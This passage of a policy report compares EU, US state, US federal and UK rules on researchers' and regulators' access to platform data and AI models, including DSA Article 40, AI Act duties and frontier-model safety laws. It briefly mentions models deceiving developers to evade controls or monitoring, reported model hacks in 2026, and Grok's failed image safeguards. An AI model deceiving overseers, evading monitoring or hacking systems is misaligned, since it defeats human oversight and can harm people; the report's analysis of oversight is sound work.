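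Goanta and Iamnitchi describe how the Irish regulator refused their team's request for TikTok data. The team, two computer scientists and a legal scholar from two Dutch universities, wanted to study how paid influencers and live streams promoted candidates on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. They requested public posts that they could not get reliably through the API, and non-public data on sharing, reported content and moderation. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the regulator refused on 19 February 2026.

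The application failed on five of seven points. According to the regulator, the team had not proved its affiliation, because its documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority. The regulator also said the team had not explained its independence fully enough, justified the data and time frames, shown that its security was sufficient, or explained how it would publish results without exposing personal data.

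Goanta and Iamnitchi accept part of the blame for the refusal. They had prepared the application like a research grant proposal, but it was a legal request that a company could challenge in court. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. The Irish regulator had also not yet published its detailed guidance when they applied. Their experience shows that the procedure is demanding, but one refusal of an early application is weak evidence that the regulator is too strict.

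AlgorithmWatch applied in the first week to study Google's AI Overviews. It asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many just read the AI summary. If readers stop visiting news sites, the sites may no longer earn enough to keep reporting. AlgorithmWatch also worries about the summaries' accuracy. In its test searches in September 2025, several summaries described Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor months after he had left office (AlgorithmWatch's *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*).

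Test searches like these can reveal errors, but only Google knows what millions of users did after reading a summary. Google sent the Commission an ad hoc risk assessment before launching AI Overviews in the EU, according to MLex's *Google’s AI Overviews face EU compliance review under EU’s DSA*, although AlgorithmWatch said it was unclear whether Google had assessed the risks before launch. Internal data could help outsiders judge whether Google's assessment was right.

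AlgorithmWatch first tried to use Article 40(4) in February 2024, for a study of chatbots before the European Parliament elections. It then waited 20 months for the delegated act to take effect. A statement by Weller in September 2026 suggests AlgorithmWatch was still waiting for the data, although Vermeulen and Lemoine had described it early that month as already using vetted access.

### Researchers' complaints and platforms' concerns

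Platforms argue that researchers might mishandle highly sensitive data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, data that an academic had collected through a Facebook app ended up with a political consultancy. Van de Kerkhof is concerned that a government could pressure a university outside the EU to hand over Europeans' data. The delegated act does not require coordinators to consult a data protection authority before they approve a transfer.

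These are good reasons for strict security but weaker ones for refusing all access, because researchers can often work with data without receiving a copy. Weller also pointed out that the same platforms regularly sell data to paying customers.

Companies also fear "fishing expeditions", broad requests without a clear research question. Researchers reply that they cannot name every data field in advance because only the company knows what it stores. Van de Kerkhof compares the data catalogue to a restaurant menu because it shows researchers what they can request. According to Bruns, the catalogues are still underdeveloped and highly superficial, so companies could reduce vague requests by improving their catalogues. A company can also claim that it does not have certain data, and neither the researcher nor the coordinator can easily check.

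The law does not define "data" either. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms take advantage of this by offering predefined sets of aggregated, anonymised numbers. These may be enough to measure how often people click on a link, but would be of little use to a researcher who wants to see how a moderation policy changed between drafts.

Some platforms have suggested that researchers propose hypotheses and let the companies test them. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo and colleagues, 2025) argues against trusting this arrangement, citing a study of the 2020 US election that Meta conducted with outside academics. The study made Meta's platforms appear better at limiting misinformation than they normally were, because it did not disclose that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithms for the election.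 Researchers with access to records of such changes could have noticed the problem. The delegated act now requires companies to supply changelogs where they are needed to understand the data.

Money and legal help are also unevenly distributed. Pierri and colleagues note that researchers often need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the long process of applying for data. They report that some platforms alluded to possible legal action in meetings with researchers. They recommend dedicated funding, standard contracts and a common classification of datasets by sensitivity. Standard contracts would also let companies and coordinators spend less time on routine applications.

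### What is a chatbot's "public data"?

When the @grok account replies to a post on X, its reply is a public post like any other, so researchers can already request it under Article 40(12). They would need the vetted route to study users' private conversations with Grok.

ChatGPT will come under Article 40 in January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine expect researchers to have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on its interface, but this could be much less than on a social network. The descriptions of custom GPTs that users publish would clearly count as publicly accessible. It is less clear whether conversations that users share through a link would count, since no public directory lists them.

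Article 40(12) is hardest to apply to new answers from a chatbot. Anyone can ask ChatGPT who is standing in an election and read its reply, which suggests that the reply is publicly accessible. OpenAI could object that the reply does not exist until someone asks for it, and that the article covers only existing data.

If researchers' right to collect data covers new answers, they could ask ChatGPT thousands of questions in several languages and compare its mistakes. By the Commission's reasoning in the X case, OpenAI could not forbid eligible researchers to collect the answers automatically. They would need access to the version that the public uses, because the same model can respond differently through an API, without the app's instructions or search tools. This right would not clearly protect attempts to defeat the chatbot's safeguards, so researchers would still need a safe harbour for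 those.

To find out whether ChatGPT influences voters or makes teenagers dependent on it, researchers would need records of private conversations, because even a large collection of test answers would not show what real users ask or how they respond. A vetted researcher might study these records in a secure environment, or ask OpenAI only for counts of conversations by topic and age group.

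## What do laws outside the EU require?

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large AI developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. The US federal government examines some models before release, under a framework it has not published. The United Kingdom tests models by agreement with their developers, but its online safety regulator can compel platforms to cooperate.

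### The template the states share

The three state laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed this template as the basis for a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

The laws apply to "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that this figure comes from a Biden-era executive order, since rescinded. It is ten times the EU threshold. The example model with 200 billion parameters, which crossed the EU threshold with 15 trillion training tokens, would need about 83 trillion to reach the American one:

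6 × 200 billion × 83 trillion ≈ 10^26 operations

Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers of frontier models must still publish basic facts about each new model and report incidents, but only large developers face civil penalties for breaking these rules. A start-up with billions from investors but little revenue would therefore not face them.

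The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. This definition does not cover election manipulation or discrimination, which the EU's rules do.

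Outsiders can read two kinds of document. The first is a framework in which a large developer explains how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks and protects unreleased weights. The company chooses the thresholds, as under the EU's Code of Practice, but it breaks the law if it does not follow its framework. The second is a transparency report, due by the time a new model is released. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved, although the laws do not expressly require them to use outside evaluators.

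Companies may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as they can. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

The US state laws require developers to publish the safety framework itself, while signatories of the EU's Code must publish only a summary, and only where necessary. However, the EU's AI Office receives unredacted frameworks and full model reports, and the state laws do not automatically give either to a state agency. Nor do they give an agency the power to demand access to a model and test it.

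The state laws are also clearer about models that a company uses only internally, which the EU's AI Act may not cover during testing. Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

### How the three laws differ

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
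| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from having good reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours, on the same basis |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Public list of large developers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
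| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Each state's attorney general can sue for the penalties. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of that revenue, while the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act would be at least 3%. Penalties for several violations could add up, but bad publicity may deter the biggest companies more.

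Many serious events would not count as reportable incidents under California's law. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts the theft of a model's weights only if it leads to death or injury, whereas the EU's Code requires a report of the theft itself within five days. The hacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in summer 2026 might not count either. A hack that injures nobody and does less than catastrophic damage counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also have materially increased catastrophic risk, and must not have happened in a test designed to provoke it.

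The public cannot read the incident reports, which are exempt from all three states' public records laws. It gets a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

California's law partly makes up for this secrecy by protecting employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe that their employer has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Other staff rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

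New York gives its regulator more power to expand the rules. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lets a new office add reporting and publication requirements, including a duty for large developers to send it their frameworks. These developers must also register, name their main owners and pay the cost of running the scheme. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general read unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators dropped that provision and a third-party audit.

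New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Governor Kathy Hochul said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch", though a power to add reporting duties would be a weak legal basis for requiring them. In November, the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

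Three states collect confidential reports, so each may see only part of a problem. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York's law lets the office pass reports to other government bodies.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the first US state to require outside checks of AI developers' claims. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from disclosure to independent verification. From 1 January 2028, large developers must hire an auditor every year. A developer that becomes large enough later has 90 days before the requirement applies.

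Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who must have demonstrated competence and experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that sells safety tests to a developer could also audit that developer. The EU's Digital Services Act is more specific. It bars auditors who sold the company other services related to the audit in the previous 12 months, and limits them to ten consecutive years with the same company.

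Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The Act names no standard for AI safety, so auditors will have to work out for themselves what a sufficient check involves.

Auditors check whether the company has complied with the section of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports, false statements and redactions. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and to delay release if the model scores above a certain level. An auditor can check whether the test took place, whether the right executive saw the result and whether the company kept its promise. The auditor does not have to judge whether the level was too high, or test the model again. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so a company could pass the audit even if it reported an incident late.

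The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can require the auditor to read them on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets but make it harder for auditors to compare documents or have a colleague check their work.

In the report, the auditor must say whether the company substantially complied with the section, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The auditor must also disclose conflicts of interest, the methods used and the kind of information reviewed. Readers can therefore tell whether the auditor examined test records or only written policies.

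Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the state. The developer may keep its redactions even if the state's emergency management agency or the attorney general asks for access. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports the state holds from public records requests, although it never requires a company to hand one over. The attorney general might still obtain one in a lawsuit.

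A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework risks a penalty. The audit could therefore give the attorney general evidence that is hard to get from outside the company, as long as the company has not redacted that evidence.

### Federal testing before release

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It tells federal agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Under the order, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The National Security Agency administers the tests, according to the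 law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

Participation in federal vetting under Trump's executive order is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Trump postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks before he signed the order because he feared that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

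Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models by using export controls, which restrict the technology that companies may supply to foreigners. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

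The order's wording supports the government's denial, because a developer can legally release a model without taking part. But a company that has just watched a rival lose its best products for 19 days will find it hard to refuse a request. In practice, Conner's description fits the most advanced models, at least while the government is willing to use export controls this way. An ordinary licensing system would also have public criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal, which would help companies as well as the public.

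Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thinks the order contains the foundations of a workable system but should have made participation compulsory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, is more concerned that it relies on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Congress could answer both objections by passing a law that makes the tests compulsory and limits what officials can do with the results.

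The government had still not published the framework by mid-October. Conner points out that outsiders therefore do not know which models it covers, who has seen it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American developer could face conflicting demands from Washington and the EU's AI Office.

*Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued in September to enforce its request for information about the framework. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release any information about it. There are good reasons to keep the hacking tests secret, because developers could train models to do well or badly on them, but publishing the procedure and the deadlines seems unlikely to endanger anyone.

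### Attempts to override the state laws

The Trump administration has also tried to weaken state regulation. After a December 2025 executive order called for a national AI policy, the Justice Department intervened in xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The privacy group EPIC has contested every such federal move since then. It argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state law, but Congress can override state laws and courts can strike them down.

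In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the draft would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Frontier developers could therefore face more frequent audits than under Illinois law. House Democrats opposed the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

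Congress had not passed a replacement by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' gains in the November midterm elections, but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

Each state law already lets developers follow federal rules on incident reporting instead of the state's own, if the state finds the federal rules at least substantially equivalent. Illinois also requires that the federal rules include equivalent independent audits. A weak federal standard would therefore not replace the state duties unless Congress explicitly overrode them.

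### The failed bill on platform data

The state laws concern models and do not give researchers access to data from social networks. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a federal bill that senators from both parties introduced in 2022 and again in 2023, would have given them that access. Researchers would have sent their proposals to the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research. If it approved a project, the platform would have had to supply the data under privacy and security safeguards, and the Federal Trade Commission would have enforced this requirement.

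The bill would also have protected researchers from lawsuits when they collected public data responsibly. It lapsed in January 2025, when that Congress ended without a vote on it in either chamber.

American researchers can still apply for data under the EU's Digital Services Act. But a team studying how a chatbot on a social network affected voters in Ohio would have to show why its findings matter for Europe, or rely on what the company offers voluntarily. If the team tests the chatbot without permission, it also faces legal risks under American law.

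### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute tests frontier models under agreements with their developers. In 2024, it and its American counterpart tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. More recently, it tested GPT-6 Astra. The institute is part of a government department and can draw on security expertise that few universities have. Companies may also speak more openly to testers who cannot fine them. But a developer can limit the institute's time and access, or stop cooperating.

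The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires search services and services where users share content to assess the risks of illegal content and, if children are likely to use them, of harm to children. The regulator, Ofcom, can demand information, watch remotely while a company tests its algorithm, and appoint an outside expert to report on the company at the company's expense. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In November 2024, Ofcom said that these rules can apply to chatbots, for instance if they search several websites or let users share the chatbot's output.

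The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets the UK government make regulations that require online services to give information to independent researchers who study online safety. Ministers would decide who qualifies, which data they can request and how to enforce the duty. Until such regulations apply, researchers cannot rely on the Act to get this information, and Boutopoulou was still arguing for better access in 2026.

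The regulations could eventually reach further than the EU's rules, because the Online Safety Act also covers services far below the EU's threshold of 45 million users, such as a small social app popular with teenagers. They could also be much narrower, because the 2025 Act does not guarantee researchers any particular kind of data.

### How these rules compare with the EU's

| | Public disclosure | Risk assessment | Independent audit | Regulator's access | Researchers' access |
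|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Training summary; Code signatories also publish safety summaries where necessary | Compulsory for models with systemic risk | None required; Code signatories normally use external evaluators | Compulsory, and can include a model's weights | No general right; Code signatories select evaluators |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Risk reports, audits and an advertising archive | Yearly for designated services, and before features with a critical impact | Yearly | Compulsory, including inspections | Public data from the company; non-public data through a national coordinator |
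| California | Frameworks and transparency reports | Under the company's own framework, for catastrophic risks | None | Incident reports and summaries on internal use; no specific power to test models | None |
| New York, from 2027 | As in California, plus a list of large developers | As in California | None | As in California, plus a power to add reporting duties | None |
| Illinois, from 2027 and 2028 | As in New York, plus redacted audit reports | As in California | Yearly from 2028 | As in California, plus redacted audit reports | None |
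| US federal government | None required; the testing framework is unpublished | No general duty | None; a draft bill proposes two a year | Up to 30 days before release, formally voluntary | None; the platform data bill lapsed |
| United Kingdom | Summaries of risk assessments from some large online services | Compulsory for online services, but not for models as such | None routinely; Ofcom can appoint an outside expert | By agreement for models; compulsory for online services | Ministers can create a right through regulations |

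## Where do the regimes overlap, and what do they leave uncovered?

In the EU, a chatbot can fall under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), under only one of them, or, for some of its risks, under neither. Two parts of the AI Act link it to the DSA. Recital 118 concerns companies that would otherwise assess the same risks twice, and Article 75 determines which authority supervises a product. Neither gives researchers access to a model.

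### When a platform's assessment counts for the model

ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 118* covers models and AI systems built into designated services. Because the DSA already requires the platform to manage its risks, the corresponding AI Act duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled". The presumption ends if significant systemic risks not covered by the DSA emerge and are identified in the model.

The presumption applies only to the extent that the model is part of the platform, so a developer that also sells the model through an API must still assess it for those uses. It also covers only duties with a counterpart in the DSA, so a platform's yearly risk report cannot replace a training summary or the protection of a model's weights.

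The exception is awkward to apply because someone has to test the model to discover a risk that the platform's assessment missed, and a provider that relies on the presumption has less reason to do so.

Scholars also differ on which risks the DSA leaves out. Karathanasis (2025), in a paper summarised in *AI Act and DSA*, counts a model's misalignment and dangerous abilities among them, because they exist before anyone builds the model into a platform. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in an early draft of *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the DSA clearly covers chemical and biological weapons as a threat to public security. If they are right, a platform's general assessment might replace specialist tests for weapons risks. It would be safer to treat a risk as covered only if the platform has assessed it.

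*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that a recital does not bind on its own, but that courts and authorities use it to interpret the articles. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a recital cannot justify departing from an article. Article 55, which contains the AI Act's risk duties, has no exemption for models inside platforms. A provider that skipped its assessment and pointed to recital 118 would therefore have a weak defence. Recital 118 is more useful on questions the articles leave open, such as how much extra evidence the AI Office should demand after a thorough DSA assessment.

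### Who supervises the product

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the AI Act in July, rewrote Article 75. Since 2 August, the AI Office alone has supervised two groups of AI systems:

- systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model underneath
- systems that are designated services or form part of one, whoever made the model.

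Four kinds of system in the first group are exceptions and remain with national authorities: systems related to products under EU safety laws, such as toys and medical devices; safety components of critical infrastructure, such as the power supply; certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions; and systems for the administration of justice. None of these exceptions applies to the second group.

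The AI Office's exclusive role covers a system's provider, but not its independent business customers. If an employer uses ChatGPT to sort job applications, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a national authority supervises the employer.

For these systems, the AI Office can order access and explanations and inspect a company's premises in the EU, an inspection power that Articles 91 to 93 do not give it for models. It can also impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on a company that obstructs it. The maximum is about €1.4 million a day for a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion.

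Under a recital of the Omnibus, the DSA's risk assessment and audit are the "first point of entry" for assessing AI systems in designated services. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards, and the Commission's DSA staff can ask for the AI Office's opinion. But officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which limits how far a company's answers can be used against it. If X gave the Commission records of Grok's failed safeguards in the DSA case, the AI Office would probably have to request them again for its own case, even though it is part of the Commission.

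### Five cases

| Case | Strictest DSA duties | AI Act duties for the model | AI Act supervisor of the product | Researchers' right to data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok inside X | Yes, for X; how far they extend into Grok is disputed | Yes; recital 118 may ease the risk duties | AI Office | Public posts from X; non-public data through a national coordinator |
| ChatGPT: search | Yes, from January 2027 | Yes; recital 118 may ease the risk duties | AI Office | The same two routes, from January 2027 |
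| ChatGPT: ordinary chat | Disputed | Yes | AI Office | Disputed |
| Open-weight model hosted by others | No, unless it is part of a designated service | Yes, for the developer, with fewer duties below the top tier | National authority, for most products that other companies build on it | None, but anyone can download the model |
| Companion app on a bought-in model | No, unless it becomes a designated service | Yes, for the model's developer | National authority | None |
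| Model used only inside its developer's company | No | None while the company only tests it; disputed once staff rely on it | AI Office, if the Act applies | None |

Grok is subject to the most rules of the five, but it exposes a flaw in recital 118. X's published yearly reports did not mention Grok as a potential risk. If the recital's presumption applied automatically, xAI would benefit from an assessment that left out Grok. xAI also offers Grok outside X, so it has to assess the model whether or not the presumption applies.

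The AI Office also enforces the new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Outsiders who check compliance risk breaking the law themselves, because a test that reveals a violation may create illegal images. Under a recital of the Omnibus, the ban on child sexual abuse material should not prevent legitimate testing, but only where national law provides a defence. A tester's risk of prosecution could therefore depend on the member state.

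If ChatGPT gives a user the wrong date for an election, the DSA may apply only if ChatGPT searched the web first. The AI Act covers the model either way, but Hacker and colleagues conclude in their draft that false answers do not meet its definition of systemic risk. That definition requires a risk to be specific to the most advanced models, and those models tend to make fewer factual errors. Under the Code, developers should consider such errors as a possible source of systemic risk, but they are not among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

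OpenAI could argue that ordinary chat is separate from the designated search service. It would then avoid the DSA's duties for chat, but it could no longer rely on recital 118 there.

Researchers can inspect an open-weight model's internal workings without permission, but nobody has complete records of how people use it, because each host keeps its own. A company that only hosts an unmodified model does not become its provider. If it builds a chatbot on the model, a national authority supervises the chatbot and the AI Office supervises the model. Someone who removes the safeguards with a little fine-tuning usually takes on none of the original developer's duties, so the version most likely to cause harm may have no provider responsible for assessing it.

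A national authority supervises the companion app, but the AI Office would take over if the model's developer bought the app company, even if the app did not change. The app must tell users that they are talking to a machine, and the AI Act bans some manipulative techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities due to age. But neither the app company nor the model's developer has a clear duty to study whether teenagers become dependent on the app.

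A national authority may also struggle to investigate the model underlying an AI system. Article 75 lets it obtain information about the model through the AI Office when it is investigating a high-risk system. That category includes hiring and education tools but not ordinary companion apps.

Models that a developer uses only internally are the hardest to classify. Article 2 of the AI Act, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers AI systems that providers place on the market or put into service, but covers general-purpose models only when providers place them on the market. Recital 97 narrows this difference by treating a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. It makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product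 or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

A model that writes the code for a public chatbot is arguably essential to that product, but a model that only suggests experiments to researchers probably isn't, even though it could help build a more dangerous successor.

### The same work twice

A study for the European Parliament in October 2025 looked at how the AI Act fits with the EU's other digital laws. MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem* reports that the study found a platform may have to prepare separate documents about the same AI tool, such as an explanation of a recommender for users and technical records for authorities. The two laws also use different methods for assessing risks, and companies cannot be sure that an assessment done under one law will count under the other.

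The European Commission's *Report on application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (DSA)* (2025) describes the DSA as "highly complementary" to other EU laws. But MediaLaws notes that the same report identifies the AI Act as one of the laws most often associated with overlaps, for instance in recommender systems and content moderation. The DMA High-Level Group, a group of EU digital regulators, also sees a problem with inconsistent terms. Its *Joint paper by the members of the HLG on Artificial Intelligence* calls for coherent interpretation to avoid both too much and too little enforcement.

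Some of this duplication is useful, because a teenager who wants to know why she sees certain videos needs a different document from an engineer checking a log. Making a company describe the same chatbot and test results in two formats for two teams at the Commission is harder to justify. The Parliament study proposes that authorities recognise each other's assessments, for example by letting a data protection assessment satisfy part of a fundamental rights assessment. They could treat the test results behind DSA and AI Act reports the same way.

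### No right to examine a model

The main gap is that the AI Act gives researchers no right to examine a model, although they can apply for a platform's data under the DSA. This gap affects even the best-covered products. With data from X, a vetted researcher might find that Grok gives worse medical advice in Polish than in English. To learn why, she might need to run controlled experiments on a fixed version of the model or look at its internal workings, but the DSA does not clearly entitle her to do either.

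Under the AI Act, outsiders get access only if the Commission or a company chooses them. The Commission appoints experts for its evaluations, and companies select evaluators under the Code. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office appoint outside experts and auditors for AI systems. A researcher with a question that neither the Commission nor the company wants to pursue has nowhere to apply for access.

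Whoever controls a model can use it to do new and harmful things, whereas a dataset records what has already happened. As with outside testing, this risk justifies strict conditions for access to weights, but it is a weak reason to deny researchers a stable copy of a product the public already uses.

### How researchers could get access

The most direct solution would be to amend the AI Act to include a procedure like the DSA's for vetted researchers. A researcher would apply to an independent body, explain her question and show that she needs the access. For most projects, API access to a fixed version of the model could be enough, with high usage limits and an assurance that other researchers could later repeat the tests. Researchers who need activations or weights could work in a secure environment controlled by the developer or a public institution.

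Companies would object that every additional user increases the risk of theft and misuse, and that researchers might learn trade secrets. Secure environments and limits on the most dangerous tests would address much of this. The workload is a more serious problem, because national coordinators have already been slow to approve applications for platform data, and requests for model access require rarer skills to assess. Unless the body had enough specialists, a new right could rarely lead to actual access. Creating the right would also take years, and legislators have just finished amending the Act without adding it.

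A quicker option is to use the DSA for models inside designated services. Researchers can already request A/B test results and changelogs, and they could also request the company's records of how a chatbot performed in safety tests. This needs no new law, but companies could reply that the DSA lets researchers obtain existing data, not run experiments. It also would not cover the companion app or the internal model.

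A revised Code could also help by letting a trusted third party, such as a university, fill some of the places that companies offer to outside evaluators. Longpre and colleagues suggested in their safe harbour paper that such a body should vet researchers. Companies would keep control over security but could not exclude their critics. But the Code is voluntary, and Meta has refused to sign it. The Commission had the power to give a code general validity throughout the EU, but the European Parliament and the Council of the EU removed that power in the Omnibus.

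Finally, the AI Office could invite researchers to propose questions and appoint some of them as experts when it evaluates a model. Those experts would get the deepest access, but only for enforcement, and confidentiality rules could prevent them from publishing what they found.

Only an amendment would create a right. Until one passes, the DSA route looks most promising for Grok and ChatGPT, because companies must answer a Digital Services Coordinator's request and the researcher chooses the research question.

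### Are the definitions too narrow or too vague?

Even with better access, researchers and companies need to know which risks to look for. In the published version of their paper, Hacker and colleagues argue that both laws rely on narrow or ambiguous ideas of systemic risk, though the DSA's are better. They start from finance, where systemic risk comes from connections between institutions, as when one bank's collapse brings down others. They would judge a risk by its scale, its harm to society beyond the sum of individual harms, whether that harm is reversible, and how unpredictably it can spread. They call the Grok images on X "a nearly perfect example" of a risk that comes from combining a model with a platform.

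The draft criticizes the AI Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models. An older model could lose its top-tier status when competitors improve, even if just as many people and businesses still depend on it. The draft gives GPT-4o as an example. This criticism is convincing, because a better model from another company does not reduce the older model's risk to the public. The presumption based on computing power softens the problem, since a model above the threshold stays in the top tier unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise.

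The draft also argues that the AI Act's requirement of a significant impact on the EU market fits poorly with harms such as discrimination or damage to democratic debate. The DSA has neither restriction.

Grok is weaker evidence that the DSA's definition is too narrow. Article 34 already lists illegal content and gender-based violence, so X could have assessed the danger under the existing wording. The interaction of many AI agents is a better example, and Hacker and colleagues include it among the risks that both laws overlook. If thousands of shopping agents from different developers reacted to the same false rumour, they could empty a retailer's shelves within minutes. Each developer might correctly find its own agent harmless, and neither law clearly requires anyone to assess the agents together.

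Karathanasis argues that vague terms such as "civic discourse" create the opposite danger, because companies that cannot tell what will satisfy the regulator carry out exhaustive and costly assessments. This takes money away from innovation, especially at small firms, without necessarily preventing harm. He wants guidelines that grade risks by severity and probability, and a "once only" principle for reporting.

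Enforcement so far suggests that companies assess too little. The Commission fined Temu and AliExpress for superficial assessments, and X's reports did not cover Grok. This evidence is one-sided, because regulators do not fine companies for assessing too much. But few small firms have 45 million users or train models in the top tier, so the systemic risk rules seldom apply to them directly. Karathanasis is more persuasive about the need for clearer guidance, which would also make it harder for large companies to justify leaving things out of their assessments.

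Broader definitions could add to the vagueness. A company could not tell from "complexity", one of Hacker and colleagues' criteria, when it has examined enough. Their idea of a combined assessment is more practical. A company would examine how AI changes the platform's risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and what new risks arise from the combination. For Grok, X could measure how often the chatbot agrees to undress someone in a photo, how far the resulting images spread, and whether seeing them leads other users to make similar requests. The same tests could support the reports under both laws.

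In their draft, Hacker and colleagues propose that the AI Office and the national coordinators support such assessments with joint guidance and procedures for sharing information. The Omnibus encourages the authorities to exchange views, but it requires the consent of the company under investigation before they use each other's information for enforcement, so the company can limit how closely the authorities work together.

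## What does a credible independent check require in practice?

A right to check a model or platform is of little use if the checker has too little access to it or depends on the company for future work. Checkers also need skill, time, a secure way to handle confidential information, and the freedom to publish. The yearly audits under the Digital Services Act (DSA), now in their third round, show the effects of lacking some of these conditions.

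### What each kind of access can show

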